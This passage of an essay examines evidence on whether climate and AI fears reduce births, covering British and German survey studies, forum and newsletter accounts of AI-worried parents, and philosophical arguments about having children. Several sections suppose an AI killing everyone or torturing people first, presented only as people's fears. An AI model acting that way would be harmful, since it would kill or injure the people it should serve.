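The paper is better known for a more dramatic comparison in its abstract, where a person entirely unconcerned about green behaviour is just over 50% more likely to have a child than a deeply committed environmentalist. Powdthavee and colleagues got this figure by extending the 2.5-point difference to two standard deviations on either side of the average, which gives chances of 29% for the unconcerned person and 19% for the environmentalist. Only 23 people in the sample were that unconcerned and only 35 that committed. The researchers acknowledge that these are extremes, but someone who reads only the abstract could easily think that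 ordinary worriers have far fewer children than everyone else.

Opinions about climate change did not reliably predict whether people had a child. When the analysis included habits, people who were more convinced of the danger were just as likely to have a child as people who were less convinced, and even without habits the difference was too small to be statistically reliable. Powdthavee and colleagues did not expect this, and suggest that actions may reveal commitment better than words. They may be right, but the result makes it harder to cite the paper as evidence that fear of collapse reduces births, because the opinion score is the study's closest measure of doom belief.

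### Would they have had fewer children anyway?

Powdthavee and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, education, income, marriage, region, physical and mental health, life satisfaction and optimism. This rules out some obvious explanations, such as green people being younger or more pessimistic about their own lives.

The study doesn't rule out other explanations. Its adjustment for marriage groups a woman who lives with her boyfriend with single women, although about half of British babies now have unmarried parents. A single person in a city-centre flat can easily walk to work and live without a car. A couple planning a family may buy a car and move to a suburb before the baby arrives. Their habits would then predict the birth without reflecting their views on the environment. The researchers also didn't know who wanted children. People who care more about freedom and self-expression than about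 money may be drawn both to green living and to a life without children, an explanation the paper discusses.

A second analysis in the same paper estimates that at any given time people with greener habits were about 10% less likely to have a first child. (The text says 1%, apparently by mistake, since the hazard ratio is 0.898.) This analysis also has a weakness of its own, because it averages each person's habits at the beginning and end of the six years. Many participants had become parents by the end, and a baby makes it harder to take the bus or keep the heating down. Some of the apparent effect could therefore come from parenthood making people's habits less green.

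In *Climate change narratives and first birth in the UK*, Weychert, Vignoli and colleagues (2026) used the same survey to investigate whether climate news puts women off having children. They counted climate stories in the Guardian and the Sun each month and matched the counts to 3,245 women of childbearing age according to the newspaper they read. Women exposed to a lot of coverage were 10% less likely to have a first child, but the difference was not statistically significant. British fertility was also falling as coverage grew, and the model does not adjust for the year, so the news may not explain any of the difference.

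The paper did find a large difference among the half of women who wanted to do more for the environment. Those with high exposure to climate news were 46% less likely to have a first child than women who were content with their lifestyle and exposed to little climate news. The paper puts this difference at 62%, but that misreads its model. The 62% comes from the figure 0.38, which measures how much more the news mattered to women who wanted to do more than to contented women. To compare the two groups, one has to multiply 0.38 by the separate effects of exposure (1.04) and attitude (1.37), which gives 0.54, or 46% less likely.

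That is still a very big effect, and it is hard to reconcile with the overall result. If the two groups of women saw similar amounts of climate news, the model's figures imply that high exposure should have reduced first births by about a third across the whole sample, but the estimated reduction was 10%. Relying on this finding would be unwise until somebody reproduces it.

### Two answers from Germany

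The German Socio-Economic Panel has asked people about their environmental worries every year since 1984, so researchers can follow some respondents through most of their childbearing years. *Too worried about the environment to have children?* (Peters, Striessnig and colleagues, 2025) found no significant link overall between these worries and whether people became parents, when they became parents, or how many children they had by 40.

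In the same team's 2023 working paper, about 60% of the 833 people whom the survey followed to at least age 40 had usually described themselves as very concerned about the environment between the ages of 16 and 23. These people were slightly more likely than the others to become parents, but the difference was well within the margin of error. In a larger group of 6,730 people, those who were very concerned in a given year were 7% less likely to have a first child the next year, but this difference was not statistically significant either.

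The exception was people born before 1970, among whom the very concerned had a first-birth rate 27% below that of their less concerned peers. This group grew up with dying forests, acid rain and the Chernobyl disaster, so climate change is unlikely to have been their main worry. Among people born since 1990, who grew up with today's climate debate, the very concerned seemed more likely to have children, but there were too few births to be confident of this.

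Golovina and Jokela used the same German survey and reached a different conclusion. In *Personal and social worries associated with the likelihood of having children* (2024), they report that childless people who were very worried about climate change were 16% less likely to become parents, after adjusting for the usual characteristics, personality and political attitudes. They used the survey's question about climate change, whereas Peters and colleagues used its older question about the environment in general.

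The two results are closer than they look. "Not significant" means the data could not rule out an effect of zero. The larger analysis by Peters and colleagues included 1,476 first births, and a rough calculation from that number suggests the true difference could be anywhere from about 17% fewer births to 4% more. Golovina and Jokela's 16% reduction is just inside that range, so the German evidence is compatible with either a modest effect or none.

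Climate was one of several worries that predicted fewer births in Golovina and Jokela's analysis. People who were very worried about the economy were 25% less likely to become parents. Worries about peace, personal health, immigration and hostility towards immigrants also predicted fewer births. People in opposite political camps tend to hold those last two worries, which suggests that people who worry a lot about the world, whatever the subject, are less inclined to have children, rather than that each worry has a separate effect. An article in N-IUSSP, an online magazine about population research, similarly argues that pessimism about the society the next generation will live in could itself discourage people from having children. If so, these people might worry about something else if the climate news improved.

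Adjusting for too much can also hide a real effect. When Peters and colleagues compared people at 40, they adjusted for whether each person was single, cohabiting or married at the end of the period. If climate worry made someone reluctant to settle down, and they had no children as a result, their childlessness would be attributed to being single. This seems likely to matter less than the problems that exaggerate the effect, but it is a reason not to treat the German null result as final.

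### How much of the fall in births could climate worry explain?

British women were having about 1.9 children each in 2010, at the rates of that year, and about 1.49 by 2022, a fall of about 22%. To estimate how much of this climate worry could explain, suppose that a share *p* of people are very worried and that worry reduces the number of children they have by a fraction *r*. Births are then (1 − *pr*) times what they would be without any worry. If the worried share rises from *p*₀ to *p*₁, births fall by

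*r*(*p*₁ − *p*₀) / (1 − *p*₀*r*).

Only an increase in worry since 2010 could help explain the decline in births since then. In Germany, the share of people who were very concerned about the environment rose from about 30% in the early 2000s to 46% in 2019, according to figures that Peters and colleagues cite. If worry in Britain rose by the same amount, and Golovina and Jokela's 16% is entirely due to worry, births would have fallen by 2.7%, or about an eighth of the actual decline. With the 7% from the German working paper, they would have fallen by 1.1%, or a twentieth of the decline. Even if nobody in Britain had been worried in 2010 and 46% were very worried by 2022, worry would explain only a third of the decline, using the 16% figure.

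The findings for green habits are similar. People whose behaviour was one standard deviation greener were about a tenth less likely to have a first child. This could account for the whole British decline only if the average person had become more than two standard deviations greener since 2010. The typical Briton would then be about as green as the 35 greenest people in a sample of nearly two thousand.

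These calculations assume that worried people who become parents have as many children as other parents, and that people who were childless at the end of a study will never have children. The second assumption is doubtful, because *Economic uncertainty and intentions to remain childless* attributes much of the British decline to fewer first births before age 30, and some people who are childless at 30 will have children later. If climate worry mostly makes people wait, it reduces the number of children they eventually have by less than calculated here.

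The timing doesn't fit well either. More than half of the British decline had already happened by 2018, when the UN report on 1.5°C appeared and climate coverage began to surge. In Germany, the birth rate rose from about 1.35 children per woman in the early 2000s to 1.54 in 2019, while environmental concern also rose. Other influences were much stronger. Cardus, a Canadian think tank, concluded that specific worries such as climate change are not the core reason for low fertility.

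Climate worry probably explains less than a twentieth of the recent decline in fertility in Britain, and could explain none of it. It could explain an eighth only if the larger German estimate reflects the effect of climate worry alone. Other rich countries may differ, but none of the studies of actual births points to a much bigger effect.

A small average difference can come from a few people forgoing children entirely. If one in fourteen very worried people had no children because of the climate and the others did not change their plans, the group would have about 7% fewer children, which is the difference the German working paper reports. People who say they are forgoing children because of the climate could be right about their own reasons and still be too few to show up in national statistics.

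The estimate may also need revising as today's young adults age. The people Hickman and colleagues surveyed in 2021 are now between 21 and 31, and most of those who will have children haven't started yet. Researchers will need another ten to fifteen years of birth records to find out how many of the 39% who were hesitant to have children stayed childless.

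## What have people who fear AI decided about having children?

A parent who answered a question on LessWrong used to think there was a 30% chance of advanced AI arriving by 2040, and decided against a second child when that estimate rose above 70%. Another user who answered the same question had worked for about four years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and belonged to its most pessimistic circle of forecasters, but was having a baby that same year. The two made different decisions even though they seem to have broadly agreed about the danger.

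Almost everything known about AI and family plans comes from people like these, who volunteered their stories online. Most of the parents among them would still choose to have children. One woman had assumed that having a child would not be worth it if the world ended within a few years. A month after her first baby was born, she suddenly felt strongly that it would have been worth it even if the world ended the next day. She was expecting her second child when she shared her story. A parent of four said AI would not have been a reason to decide against children.

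Some of those who would refuse had other reasons. One user expected superintelligence within five years and thought that people should not create new lives in the meantime, but had already taken that position in 2012. It is hard to know how many people would have chosen differently without the threat, as it is with the childless Americans who told Pew that the environment was one of several major reasons.

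Nikola Jurkovic gives the fullest account of losing hope of having a family because of AI. In *Mourning a life without AI* (Jurkovic, 2025), he writes that he had hoped to raise children in a world similar to today's but now probably won't. He thinks AI will more likely than not kill everyone within twenty years. Even if he survives, he expects superhuman AI to make the world unrecognisable, so he still wouldn't have the life he wanted. He rejects the idea of raising a family in a realistic simulation of the old world, because simulated children without feelings don't appeal to him and he thinks it would be wrong to make children with feelings live in a worse world than the one outside.

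A commenter called Nina, who works in AI, told Jurkovic that he should say he didn't *want* to raise a family. She thought he had a better than 90% chance of bringing up children in a fairly normal way if he tried. Most of their disagreement was about AI. He put his p(doom) at about two-thirds, while she gave superintelligence only a 1% chance of arriving within twenty years. But she also argued that someone whose p(doom) was fairly high but below 50% could still expect to raise a family. Jurkovic replied that by "having a family" he meant raising children to 18, and that extinction within about nineteen years would make that impossible.

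### Raising children anyway

Julia Wise has worked for many years in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible. She already had children when she wrote *Raising children on the eve of AI* (Wise, 2024), so she was mostly deciding how to raise them. She usually imagines them going to college and getting jobs, "but with better phones". She finds it hard to picture the alternatives, which range from mass death to a world of plenty.

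Wise compares an ordinary education today to training a child as a blacksmith in 1750, when factories were on the way. But she acknowledges that factories took a long time to replace blacksmiths, so a parent in 1750 would have been wrong to skip the training. Many groups have wrongly expected the world to end, and she doesn't want to leave her children unprepared for a fairly normal future by making the same mistake.

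Her solution is to hedge. Her children go to the local public school, partly because the pandemic convinced her that they would be no happier at home. But she tries to live as if life might be short, with more hugs, fun and travel, even when it means missing school. These changes do little harm if no catastrophe comes. She thinks a reasonably happy life is worth having even if it is cut short, and her older children told her they were glad to be alive whether or not humans last much longer.

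Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a popular newsletter about AI, was more emphatic in a 2023 post of practical advice for worried readers. He told them to have children, arguing that children would make their lives and the world better even if the world then ended. He would consider exceptions only for a very small number of people with a special ability to reduce the danger.

Both wrote well before the shorter forecasts of 2026, and it is unclear whether they would give the same advice today. But neither relied on the child having a long life, so shorter timelines alone would not refute their arguments.

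### Babies and safety work

The parent who gave up a second child thought the answer depended largely on whether a person was working to reduce the risk from AI and whether a child would seriously get in the way, as it would for that parent. Pepino had much the same motive for putting her time into climate activism, but short timelines make the conflict worse. A climate activist who has a baby may lose a few years of a campaign that will last for decades, while a safety researcher who has one in 2027 would be short of sleep in the years that many colleagues expect to be decisive.

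One person who replied to Jurkovic expected a baby to bring out a strong urge to protect it. They didn't want to feel helpless to defend it against AI while childcare took up time they could have spent trying to prevent an AI disaster. They plan to become a parent after the singularity, the point at which superhuman AI transforms the world, when they hope to offer a child a safe home.

Another commenter would rather "lose a war with one more person on my team" and thinks it can be right to have a child who will probably die at ten or twenty. But this person has no family either, because they are busy and can't afford much childcare. They would strongly consider starting one if they had a million dollars. Wise suggests that parents who want to keep working can compromise by spending a lot on childcare, but only people with enough money can do that.

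People who work on these risks disagree about how much parenthood reduces what they can achieve. Mowshowitz argued that nobody can do creative work all day, so children reduce their output less than people expect. Wise doesn't believe that parenting makes people more productive or motivated, especially mothers. When Anna Salamon and Oliver Habryka, two organisers in the LessWrong community, debated the question in *Anna and Oliver discuss children and x risk*, readers collected examples of successful parents. Jeff Bezos has four children, and the computer scientists David Patterson and Judea Pearl had theirs in their twenties, before their most important work. These examples don't show who looked after the children, and they can't show how many other parents' careers stalled, because readers chose these men for their success.

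Wise accepts that some people will put their work first and that others will have children even if their work suffers. But she writes that it would be "corrosive for a field" if forgoing children became a signal of being a "Dedicated, High-Impact Person". She has good reason to worry, because a young researcher might then give up a family to win colleagues' respect, not because they believed it would help anyone.

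### Should people wait, or hurry?

Babies are exhausting, and many parents find children more rewarding as they get older. One LessWrong user argued that anyone who thinks disaster may well be two years away has a solid reason not to spend those years pregnant or caring for an infant. A simple model shows how high the risk must be for this argument to hold.

Suppose that each of the first *k* years with a child is as unpleasant for the parent as each later year is pleasant, and that the chance of surviving any given year is *s*. Of all the years that the parent can expect to have with the child, a share *s*^*k* will come after the hard ones. The good years therefore outweigh the bad if

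*s*^*k* > 1/2.

In other words, the parent comes out ahead if they are more likely than not to survive the hard years. If only the first two years are hard, having a child is a bad deal only if the risk is above 29% a year. Somebody who expects a 50% risk over ten years, spread evenly, has a 71% chance of surviving five hard years, so even they would come out ahead.

The answer depends heavily on how bad the hard years are. If each is three times as bad as a later year is good, the parent needs a 75% chance of surviving them, so the person with the 71% chance should not have a child. The model also ignores the child's happiness and the anguish of parents who expect their child to die. Still, it suggests that the difficulty of the early years is a strong reason against having a child only for people with extremely short timelines or a strong dislike of caring for babies.

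The same model gives no reason to put off having a child. If the risk is the same every year, a person who waits five years and survives faces the same odds as before. At a 50% risk over ten years, waiting five years loses 29% of the time they could expect to have with the child. Short timelines can therefore be a reason to hurry. One LessWrong user recommended having children as soon as possible, both for this reason and because older children will leave parents more attention for dealing with great upheaval if AI later causes it. This advice is easier to find than reports from people who say they followed it.

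Waiting makes more sense for someone who expects most of the danger to fall within a few years, with relative safety afterwards. They can see whether humanity survives and then have a child in a safer world. For women in particular, how much waiting reduces the chance of having a child depends heavily on age. The French demographer Henri Leridon estimated in 2004 that a woman who starts trying at 30 has a 91% chance of conceiving within four years, without treatment, and having a live birth. Her chance falls by 7 percentage points, to 84%, if she waits until 35, and by another 20, to 64%, if she waits until 40.

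A woman who delays having children until the future of AI is clearer also has to learn something useful while she waits, and she may not. Someone who decided at the end of 2023 to wait three years would now be three years older. Forecast timelines for AI have shortened since then, but it is no clearer whether people will survive.

Losing fertility makes no difference if everyone dies. If AI goes very well, medicine may be able to help people have children at any age, as those who plan to become parents after the singularity seem to assume. Losing fertility matters most if life goes on much as before, so people who wait to have children risk the most if their belief in doom is mistaken. One parent on LessWrong made this point by asking someone considering not having children to imagine having none and then seeing no catastrophe.

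### From forums to the school gate

In September 2026, the fear reached many parents who had never read LessWrong. *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026), which CNN published about three weeks after Coxon resigned, describes how Molly Kinder came across the warnings while walking home from her children's school in Washington, DC. She had just hugged her four-year-old goodbye, and she stopped in the street. Kinder knows more about AI than most parents, because she left a research institute to start an organisation that studies how it affects jobs. But she said, "I immediately reacted to it as a mother."

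Kinder, who is 46 and has three children, fears for the family she already has. A parent of two toddlers describes a similar, "slightly visceral" fear in the Effective Altruism Forum post *Is anyone else also getting more worried about hard takeoff*, and expects superhuman AI within the children's lifetimes. Neither story is evidence that people are having fewer children. A parent can be terrified for a child without regretting having one, and might even want another.

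For the documentary *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, the directors Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell asked several heads of AI companies whether it was still safe to have children, and they largely said yes, Lee reported for the news site DigitalToday. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wasn't worried about children growing up with AI, although he also said children would never be smarter than AI, according to *The AI industry's biggest names have thoughts*.

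These executives have an obvious commercial reason to reassure the public. Altman has at least acted on his view. VnExpress' *How tech titans raise their children in the digital age* reports that his son was born in February 2025. But having a child is weak evidence that a parent thinks AI is safe, since the former employee of Soares's institute had one while expecting the worst.

### What forum posts can't show

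No published survey appears to have asked people whether fear of AI has changed their plans to have children. The closest evidence is Pew's 2024 survey, in which many people who expected to stay childless cited the state of the world as a reason. Some of them may have been thinking of AI, but war and politics seem more likely in 2024. Birth records can't show any effect yet, because babies conceived after Coxon's warning won't be born until about June 2027.

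Forum posts show that some people have forgone a child because of AI and what reasons they give, but not how common this is. Parents who are happy with their decision may be more willing to answer a stranger's question than people who grieve for a family they wanted or who quietly stopped trying. LessWrong's readers are also mostly young men. Many of them would not have children yet anyway, and few have to decide as soon as a woman of 38 does. Nobody seems to have followed up on whether those who were waiting later became parents.

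A post also gives only one person's view of a decision that couples usually make together. One of Wise's readers wanted children with his or her girlfriend but tried not to mention AI around her because a podcast about it had made her very anxious. Researchers who surveyed only the girlfriend could miss AI's influence on the couple's plans.

### Why there is no AI birth strike

People who fear AI do not seem to have started anything like BirthStrike or Emma Lim's pledge. The forum discussions are more like Conceivable Future's house parties, except that the people in them make no political demand.

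A birth strike would put even less pressure on governments over AI than over climate change. It would take twenty years to leave a government short of workers, and people with short AI timelines don't expect the world to continue in its present form for that long. If AI can do most jobs by then, the government will hardly need the missing workers. People who fear AI and have the right skills can work on making it safer, so they may see childlessness as a sacrifice for that work rather than a form of protest.

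It is too early to conclude that nobody will try. Climate change had worried the public for decades when Conceivable Future began in 2014, but most people first heard AI researchers warn of extinction only three months ago.

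## Is it wrong to have a child who may face catastrophe?

In 2010 the philosopher Peter Singer asked in the New York Times whether the present generation should be the last. He thought not, but one reader replied, "I love my children so much that I didn't have them." Many birth strikers felt much the same. In *On the Permissibility of Procreation*, Bierson (2021) rejects both this argument, which is based on harm to the child, and the one based on emissions.

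### Two versions of the argument

For climate change, the argument goes like this:

1. A child born now will probably live for about eighty years in a worsening climate.
2. The worsening climate will make the child suffer seriously.
3. It is wrong to create someone whom you expect to suffer seriously.
4. So it is wrong to have a child now.

For AI, it goes like this:

1. AI will probably kill everyone while a child born now is still young.
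2. The child will be happy until then.
3. It is wrong to create someone whose life will probably end so early, even if it is a happy one.
4. So it is wrong to have a child now.

The climate argument depends mostly on how badly the child would suffer. Almost everyone agrees it would be wrong to knowingly create a child who will feel nothing but pain, and almost nobody objects to creating a child who will get hay fever. People disagree about where a life in a warming world falls between these two cases.

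The argument against having children because of AI depends on a moral claim about short lives. Someone could accept the forecast and still question whether it is wrong to have a child who would live ten happy years.

### Could the child have had a better life?

The *non-identity problem* is the puzzle of how a choice can wrong a person who would not otherwise have existed. The British philosopher Derek Parfit illustrated it in *Energy Policy and the Further Future* (1983) with a fourteen-year-old girl who decides to have a baby. Her family tell her to wait, because a child born now will have a poor start in life. But if she waits, a different egg and sperm will meet, and she will have a different child instead of the boy she would have now. Having the boy now does not make things worse for him as long as his life is worth living, but Parfit still thought she should have waited.

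Parfit then imagined a second girl in the same position, except that she knows an illness will make her sterile within a year. The only way she can avoid giving a child a poor start is never to have one. He saw no objection to her having the baby, even though her child would fare just as badly as the first girl's.

Most people who fear climate change are in the second girl's position. A child born in 2036 will probably face a hotter world than one born in 2026, so waiting will not lead to a child with better prospects. They have to choose between having a child who lives through the warming and having no child.

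With AI, the answer depends on when the danger comes. A woman of 25 who expects the next few years to settle whether AI causes a catastrophe resembles the first girl. She could wait and then have a different child with much better prospects, so she has a moral reason to wait as well as a prudent one. A woman of 40 resembles the second girl, as does anyone who thinks the risk will be the same every year.

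Parfit also imagined a community that adopts a risky energy policy, and two centuries later leaking radiation kills thousands of people. The policy has affected who met whom and when they conceived, so none of the victims would have existed without it. Their lives were well worth living, so the policy was not worse for them. Parfit still objected to the policy, because he thought an act can be wrong even if it is worse for no one. The community could have chosen a safer policy, and the people born under it would have escaped the disaster. A couple who have a child in a dangerous world usually cannot choose a safer one, so one can condemn the people who create a danger without condemning those who have children despite it.

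Parents can do wrong by having a child even if the child's life is worth living. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* describes a case by the philosopher Gregory Kavka in which a couple accept $50,000 to conceive a child and hand it over as a slave. The slave's life is worth living, and this particular child would not have existed without the contract, but the couple have still done something outrageous. One explanation is that they showed no proper concern for the child. On that view, parents who have honestly weighed what their child may suffer against what would make the life good have a much better defence. Many people who agonise about having children would easily pass this test. But concern can't be enough by itself, since a conscientious parent may still misjudge how bad things will be.

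### Does a happy life count in favour?

Most people believe there is a strong reason not to create a miserable child, but no reason to create a happy one for the child's own sake. The American philosopher Jeff McMahan named this pair of beliefs *the asymmetry*. Jan Narveson had earlier expressed the second belief by saying that we favour "making people happy" but are neutral about "making happy people". On this view, a couple who stop at two children do not wrong the happy third child they might have had.

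The asymmetry is hard to justify, because if a child's misery counts against creating it, its happiness should apparently count in favour. The philosopher Melinda Roberts answers that a loss matters morally only in a future where the person who suffers it exists, so the happiness that a never-born child misses doesn't count. Giving up the asymmetry also causes problems. If happy lives do count in favour, couples may have a duty to keep having children, and an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living could be better than a smaller one that flourishes, a conclusion Parfit called "repugnant".

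Travis Rieder, a bioethicist at Johns Hopkins University, has applied the asymmetry to climate change. In his version, any suffering in a child's life is a reason not to create the child, and happiness is never a reason in favour. Rieder thinks this reason was weak for his own parents, who could expect him to live better than they had, and their wish for a child outweighed it. But he expects a child born today to see food and water shortages, deadly heat and mass migration, so he thinks the reason grows stronger with each generation. Taking other duties into account as well, he argues that many couples should have at most two children, but not that everyone should remain childless.

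Rieder's version is stricter than McMahan's, which compares the whole life, good and bad together, with no life at all. Under McMahan's, happiness can't create a duty to have a child, but it can make up for suffering within the child's life. Parents then have no reason to avoid having a child who would live eighty years with some frightening summers and a lot of joy. Rieder expects his readers' children to have lives worth living, so his argument works only if their good years can't make up for the bad ones. Hardly anyone judges their own life that way, which seems a good reason to prefer McMahan's version.

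Neither version of the asymmetry gives the AI argument much support. A child who dies at ten misses seventy years that would probably have been mostly good, but under the asymmetry, a lack of happiness is not a reason against creating anyone. Rieder's version even oddly implies that parents have a weaker reason to avoid creating a child who dies suddenly at ten than one who lives to eighty, because the first will probably have suffered less in total.

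Death harms a child by taking away her future, which is why killing her would be a terrible crime. But that harm doesn't show that her parents were wrong to have her, because they could never have given her that future. If the forecast was right, they could only choose between her living for ten years and her never existing.

### What an expected lifespan of 45 years hides

Suppose that a child has a 50% chance of dying at ten and will otherwise live to eighty. The expected lifespan is

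0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 80 = 45 years.

If a child has a chance *p* of dying at ten and otherwise lives to 80, the expected lifespan is 80 − 70*p* years. A 10% risk gives 73 years, about the average life expectancy in the world today. An 85% risk gives 20.5 years.

In the 50% case, the average lifespan is 45 years, but the child either dies before secondary school or grows old. If everyone died at 45, the average would be the same, but people would have time to fall in love, have careers and raise children.

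The average also assumes that every year is worth the same and that a good chance of a long life can make up for the chance of a short one. To see how much depends on this, let a full life be worth 80 and a life that ends at ten be worth *x*. The child's prospects are good on balance if

80(1 − *p*) + *px* > 0.

At a 50% risk, the prospects are worthwhile unless *x* is −80 or lower, which would mean that a life ending at ten is as bad as a full life is good. At an 85% risk, the threshold is about −14, so a moderately bad short life would be enough to make the prospects not worthwhile. But if the ten years are happy and the end is quick, *x* is positive, and the prospects are worthwhile at any level of risk.

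Someone who accepts the asymmetry might reject this sum, because it counts the long happy life in favour of creating the child. They would ask only whether the child might have a bad life. But ten happy years don't seem to be a bad life, so they too would need a further objection to having the child.

### When half of all children died

Several people on LessWrong have compared the threat from AI to the dangers children faced in the past. Historical records suggest that roughly a quarter of babies died in their first year and nearly half of children died before they grew up. If half died at an average age of two and the rest lived to 55, the expected lifespan was 28.5 years, far below 45. Few people think almost all parents before the nineteenth century wronged their children by having them. If those parents did nothing wrong, a 50% chance of an early death is not enough to make having a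 child wrong.

One commenter rejected the comparison because parents in the past assumed that their children would grow up and have families. That seems unlikely when almost everyone knew parents who had buried a child. A better objection is that those parents could do little about the danger, because they had no reliable contraception and no reason to expect a safer time soon. Most were therefore in the position of Parfit's second girl. Their example doesn't justify having a child now for someone who can wait for the danger from AI to pass.

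Another commenter pointed out that smallpox might take one child and spare another, while AI would kill them all together. If two siblings each have an independent 50% chance of dying young, their parents have a 75% chance of having to bury at least one child and a 25% chance of losing both. If there is instead a 50% chance of human extinction, either both children live or both die along with their parents.

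Extinction is far worse for humanity than one person's death, because nobody is left to have more children or remember the dead. That is an excellent reason to prevent extinction but a poor reason not to have a child. The child doesn't make extinction more likely, and for the child, dying along with everyone else is probably no worse than dying while others survive.

The comparison is also biased, because everyone who now forgives those parents is descended from children who survived. The children who died often did so painfully, and many were too young to have had much happiness first, so people may judge their ancestors too kindly. Even so, a child who had ten healthy years before a sudden death would have had a better life than many of those children.

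### Foresight, suffering and consent

The case against having the child is more persuasive when it focuses on what parents know. An antinatalist (someone who thinks it is wrong to have children at all) argued on LessWrong that nobody chooses to have a child they know will die of cancer at ten. If such a child learned that her parents had never expected her to have a first kiss or learn to drive, she might feel that life was a cruel joke.

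Someone else replied that a child with cancer dies before her classmates, but in an extinction everyone born on the same day dies together. This removes the unfairness, though the child loses just as many years. Another person said they would still have wanted to exist even if their parents had known they would die at ten. That view deserves some weight, but it comes from someone who lived to adulthood.

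Foresight usually makes people more blameworthy. Parfit imagined a drunk driver whose victim loses a leg and so escapes conscription into a war that would have killed him. The driver saved the victim's life but is still to blame, because he could have predicted only the injury. Parents who expect a catastrophe are different, since they can foresee the good years as well as the end. They knowingly accept a danger to their child, but they are not reckless in the way the driver was.

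A more serious worry is that the child might suffer before dying. One LessWrong user broke the danger into steps: AI arrives during the child's life, turns out to be unsafe, makes life much worse, kills everyone, does so violently, and tortures people first. The user saw no reason for an AI to take the last two steps, because killing everyone quickly would be easier. That is a fair point about deliberate cruelty, but people could suffer for years without it, for example in a war fought with AI weapons or a famine after the economy broke down. Others in these discussions feared a dictatorship that AI made impossible to overthrow.

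A child may also suffer from the expectation of doom. A nine-year-old who overhears that everyone will be dead by 2035 could be frightened for years, even if the forecast is wrong. Parents have some control over this, and several people advised against raising a child in an atmosphere of constant anxiety.

The argument that it is acceptable to have a child whose life may be short but happy works only if the end is quick and the child does not grow up in dread. Someone who expects a long decline under AI has much the same reason to worry as someone who fears climate change, because in both cases the decision depends on how much the child would suffer.

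Finally, the child cannot consent to being born. Parfit discussed a surgeon who saves an unconscious patient from blindness but leaves a scar on his face. The surgeon deserves no blame, although the patient never agreed to the operation. Parents could defend themselves in the same way, but Parfit noted that the patient is better off than he would otherwise have been, while it is disputed whether coming into existence benefits anyone.

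The American philosopher Seana Shiffrin illustrates this difference with a story about a rich man who drops gold bars from a plane as gifts and breaks a bystander's arm. The injured man may be glad of the gold, but he was in no danger and had not agreed to the risk. A child who does not yet exist is in no danger either. This objection applies to every birth, though, because all children face illness and death without having agreed to them, even in the safest times. Someone who thinks ordinary parents do nothing wrong has to explain how much extra danger would make having a child wrong.

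### How bad would the child's life be?

Most children born in rich countries will probably live well despite climate change. In The Point's *On Choosing Life*, Anastasia Berg, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, and Rachel Wiseman, an editor, take the dangers of warming very seriously but doubt that the children of American environmentalists will suffer the most from it. Climate Action Tracker counted more than 50,000 heat deaths in Europe last summer, or roughly one for every 15,000 Europeans. That toll is terrible, but it doesn't make the typical European life a bad one. A child born today will face a higher risk in old age, since heat is most dangerous to the elderly, but will have lived most of their life by then.

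Elizabeth Cripps, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, warns affluent parents against taking too much comfort from this. She thinks they are wrong to assume that their children will escape disaster or that governments and international bodies will solve the problem.

But Cripps also defends having children in *Why it can be OK to have kids in the climate emergency*, arguing that people need not make extreme sacrifices to avoid adding a little to a harm that millions cause together. Going without children is such a sacrifice for many. Involuntarily childless people often suffer grief and depression, and women of colour may have special reason to value bearing children because others have so often denied them that right.

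This defence excuses a baby's emissions better than it excuses harm to the baby. Cripps accepts that you must not bash an innocent person's head against a wall, even to save your own. Similarly, parents' longing for a child could not excuse having one whose life warming was going to ruin. Her defence therefore depends on the child having reasonably good prospects.

People also disagree about how good those prospects must be. Berg told Harvard Gazette's *What's the point of kids?* (2024) that the hundreds of millennials she and Wiseman had spoken to felt obliged to guarantee their children a standard of living at least as high as their own. Earlier generations had children "no matter the risk or the cost". The millennials' standard seems too strict, because a child could grow up poorer than her parents, in a hotter and less stable country, and still live better than almost anyone born before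 1900.

This reply is weaker for families who depend on rain-fed farming in Zambia, whose children face far more danger. If the argument from harm to the child works anywhere, it probably works there, which would mean that the people who did least to cause the warming should give up the most. An interviewee in Green's *A World Without Children* (2021) said that "everybody's kids deserve a chance at a healthy life". That suggests rich countries should reduce the danger before anyone tells poor families to have fewer children, though it doesn't refute the argument.

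The forecast may also be wrong. In *Raising children on the eve of AI*, Wise recalls that a friend's parents asked their priest in the 1980s whether it was right to have a child when there might be a nuclear war. He said yes, and there was no war. The story shows that a reasonable fear can lead people to give up having a family because of a catastrophe that never happens. It doesn't prove that the priest gave good advice, because a person can survive a risk that was not worth taking.

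Under the asymmetry, mistakenly deciding to have a child is more serious than mistakenly deciding not to, because it may hurt a real person. Parents who forgo a child by mistake lose a great deal themselves but wrong nobody. Doubt about the future can therefore be a reason for caution, but only if there is a substantial chance that the child's life would be worse than no life. Warming in a rich country does not seem to create such a chance, and neither does sudden extinction, but a long collapse might.

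Berg and Wiseman suspect that people who give climate change as their reason are often "already leaning against having kids" (quoted in The Hedgehog Review, 2024). In Pew's survey, most people who expected to stay childless simply didn't want children, which fits this suspicion. But the climate argument could be sound even if the people who make it already didn't want children.

### Are children needed for a good future?

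Berg told the Catholic magazine Commonweal that many things people care about, such as art, knowledge and political reform, depend on there being a human future, so anyone invested in that future must accept that it is legitimate for people to have children. This is a good reply to someone who thinks that nobody should have them. But, as Berg recognises, it doesn't give any particular couple a reason to have a child, so a birth striker who is happy for other people to become parents is being consistent. The argument helps even less with AI, because a baby born in 2027 could not keep humanity going if AI killed everyone in 2035.

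Some people hope instead that their own child will help to prevent a catastrophe. Green's interviewee objected strongly to this, saying that people who tell a woman her children will save the world imply that the children of white, educated parents are worth more than others. A more general objection comes from Immanuel Kant, who held that we must never treat a person merely as a means. It applies to parents who conceive a child so that the child can become a climate scientist.

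Parents who hope their child will do some good can also want her for her own sake, in which case they are not treating her merely as a means. One test is whether they would be just as glad if she became an accountant and never thought about the climate. Recruiting one's own children is also inefficient. As one LessWrong user pointed out, anyone who wants other people to do useful work would do better to help students who are already interested.

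The same objection applies to having a baby as a gesture. WBUR's *In This Era Of Climate Peril* calls having a child "a declaration of optimism" and a political statement that answers BirthStrike's. But the baby didn't choose to make a statement and will have to live with the consequences if the optimism is misplaced, whereas a birth striker makes her point without involving a child.

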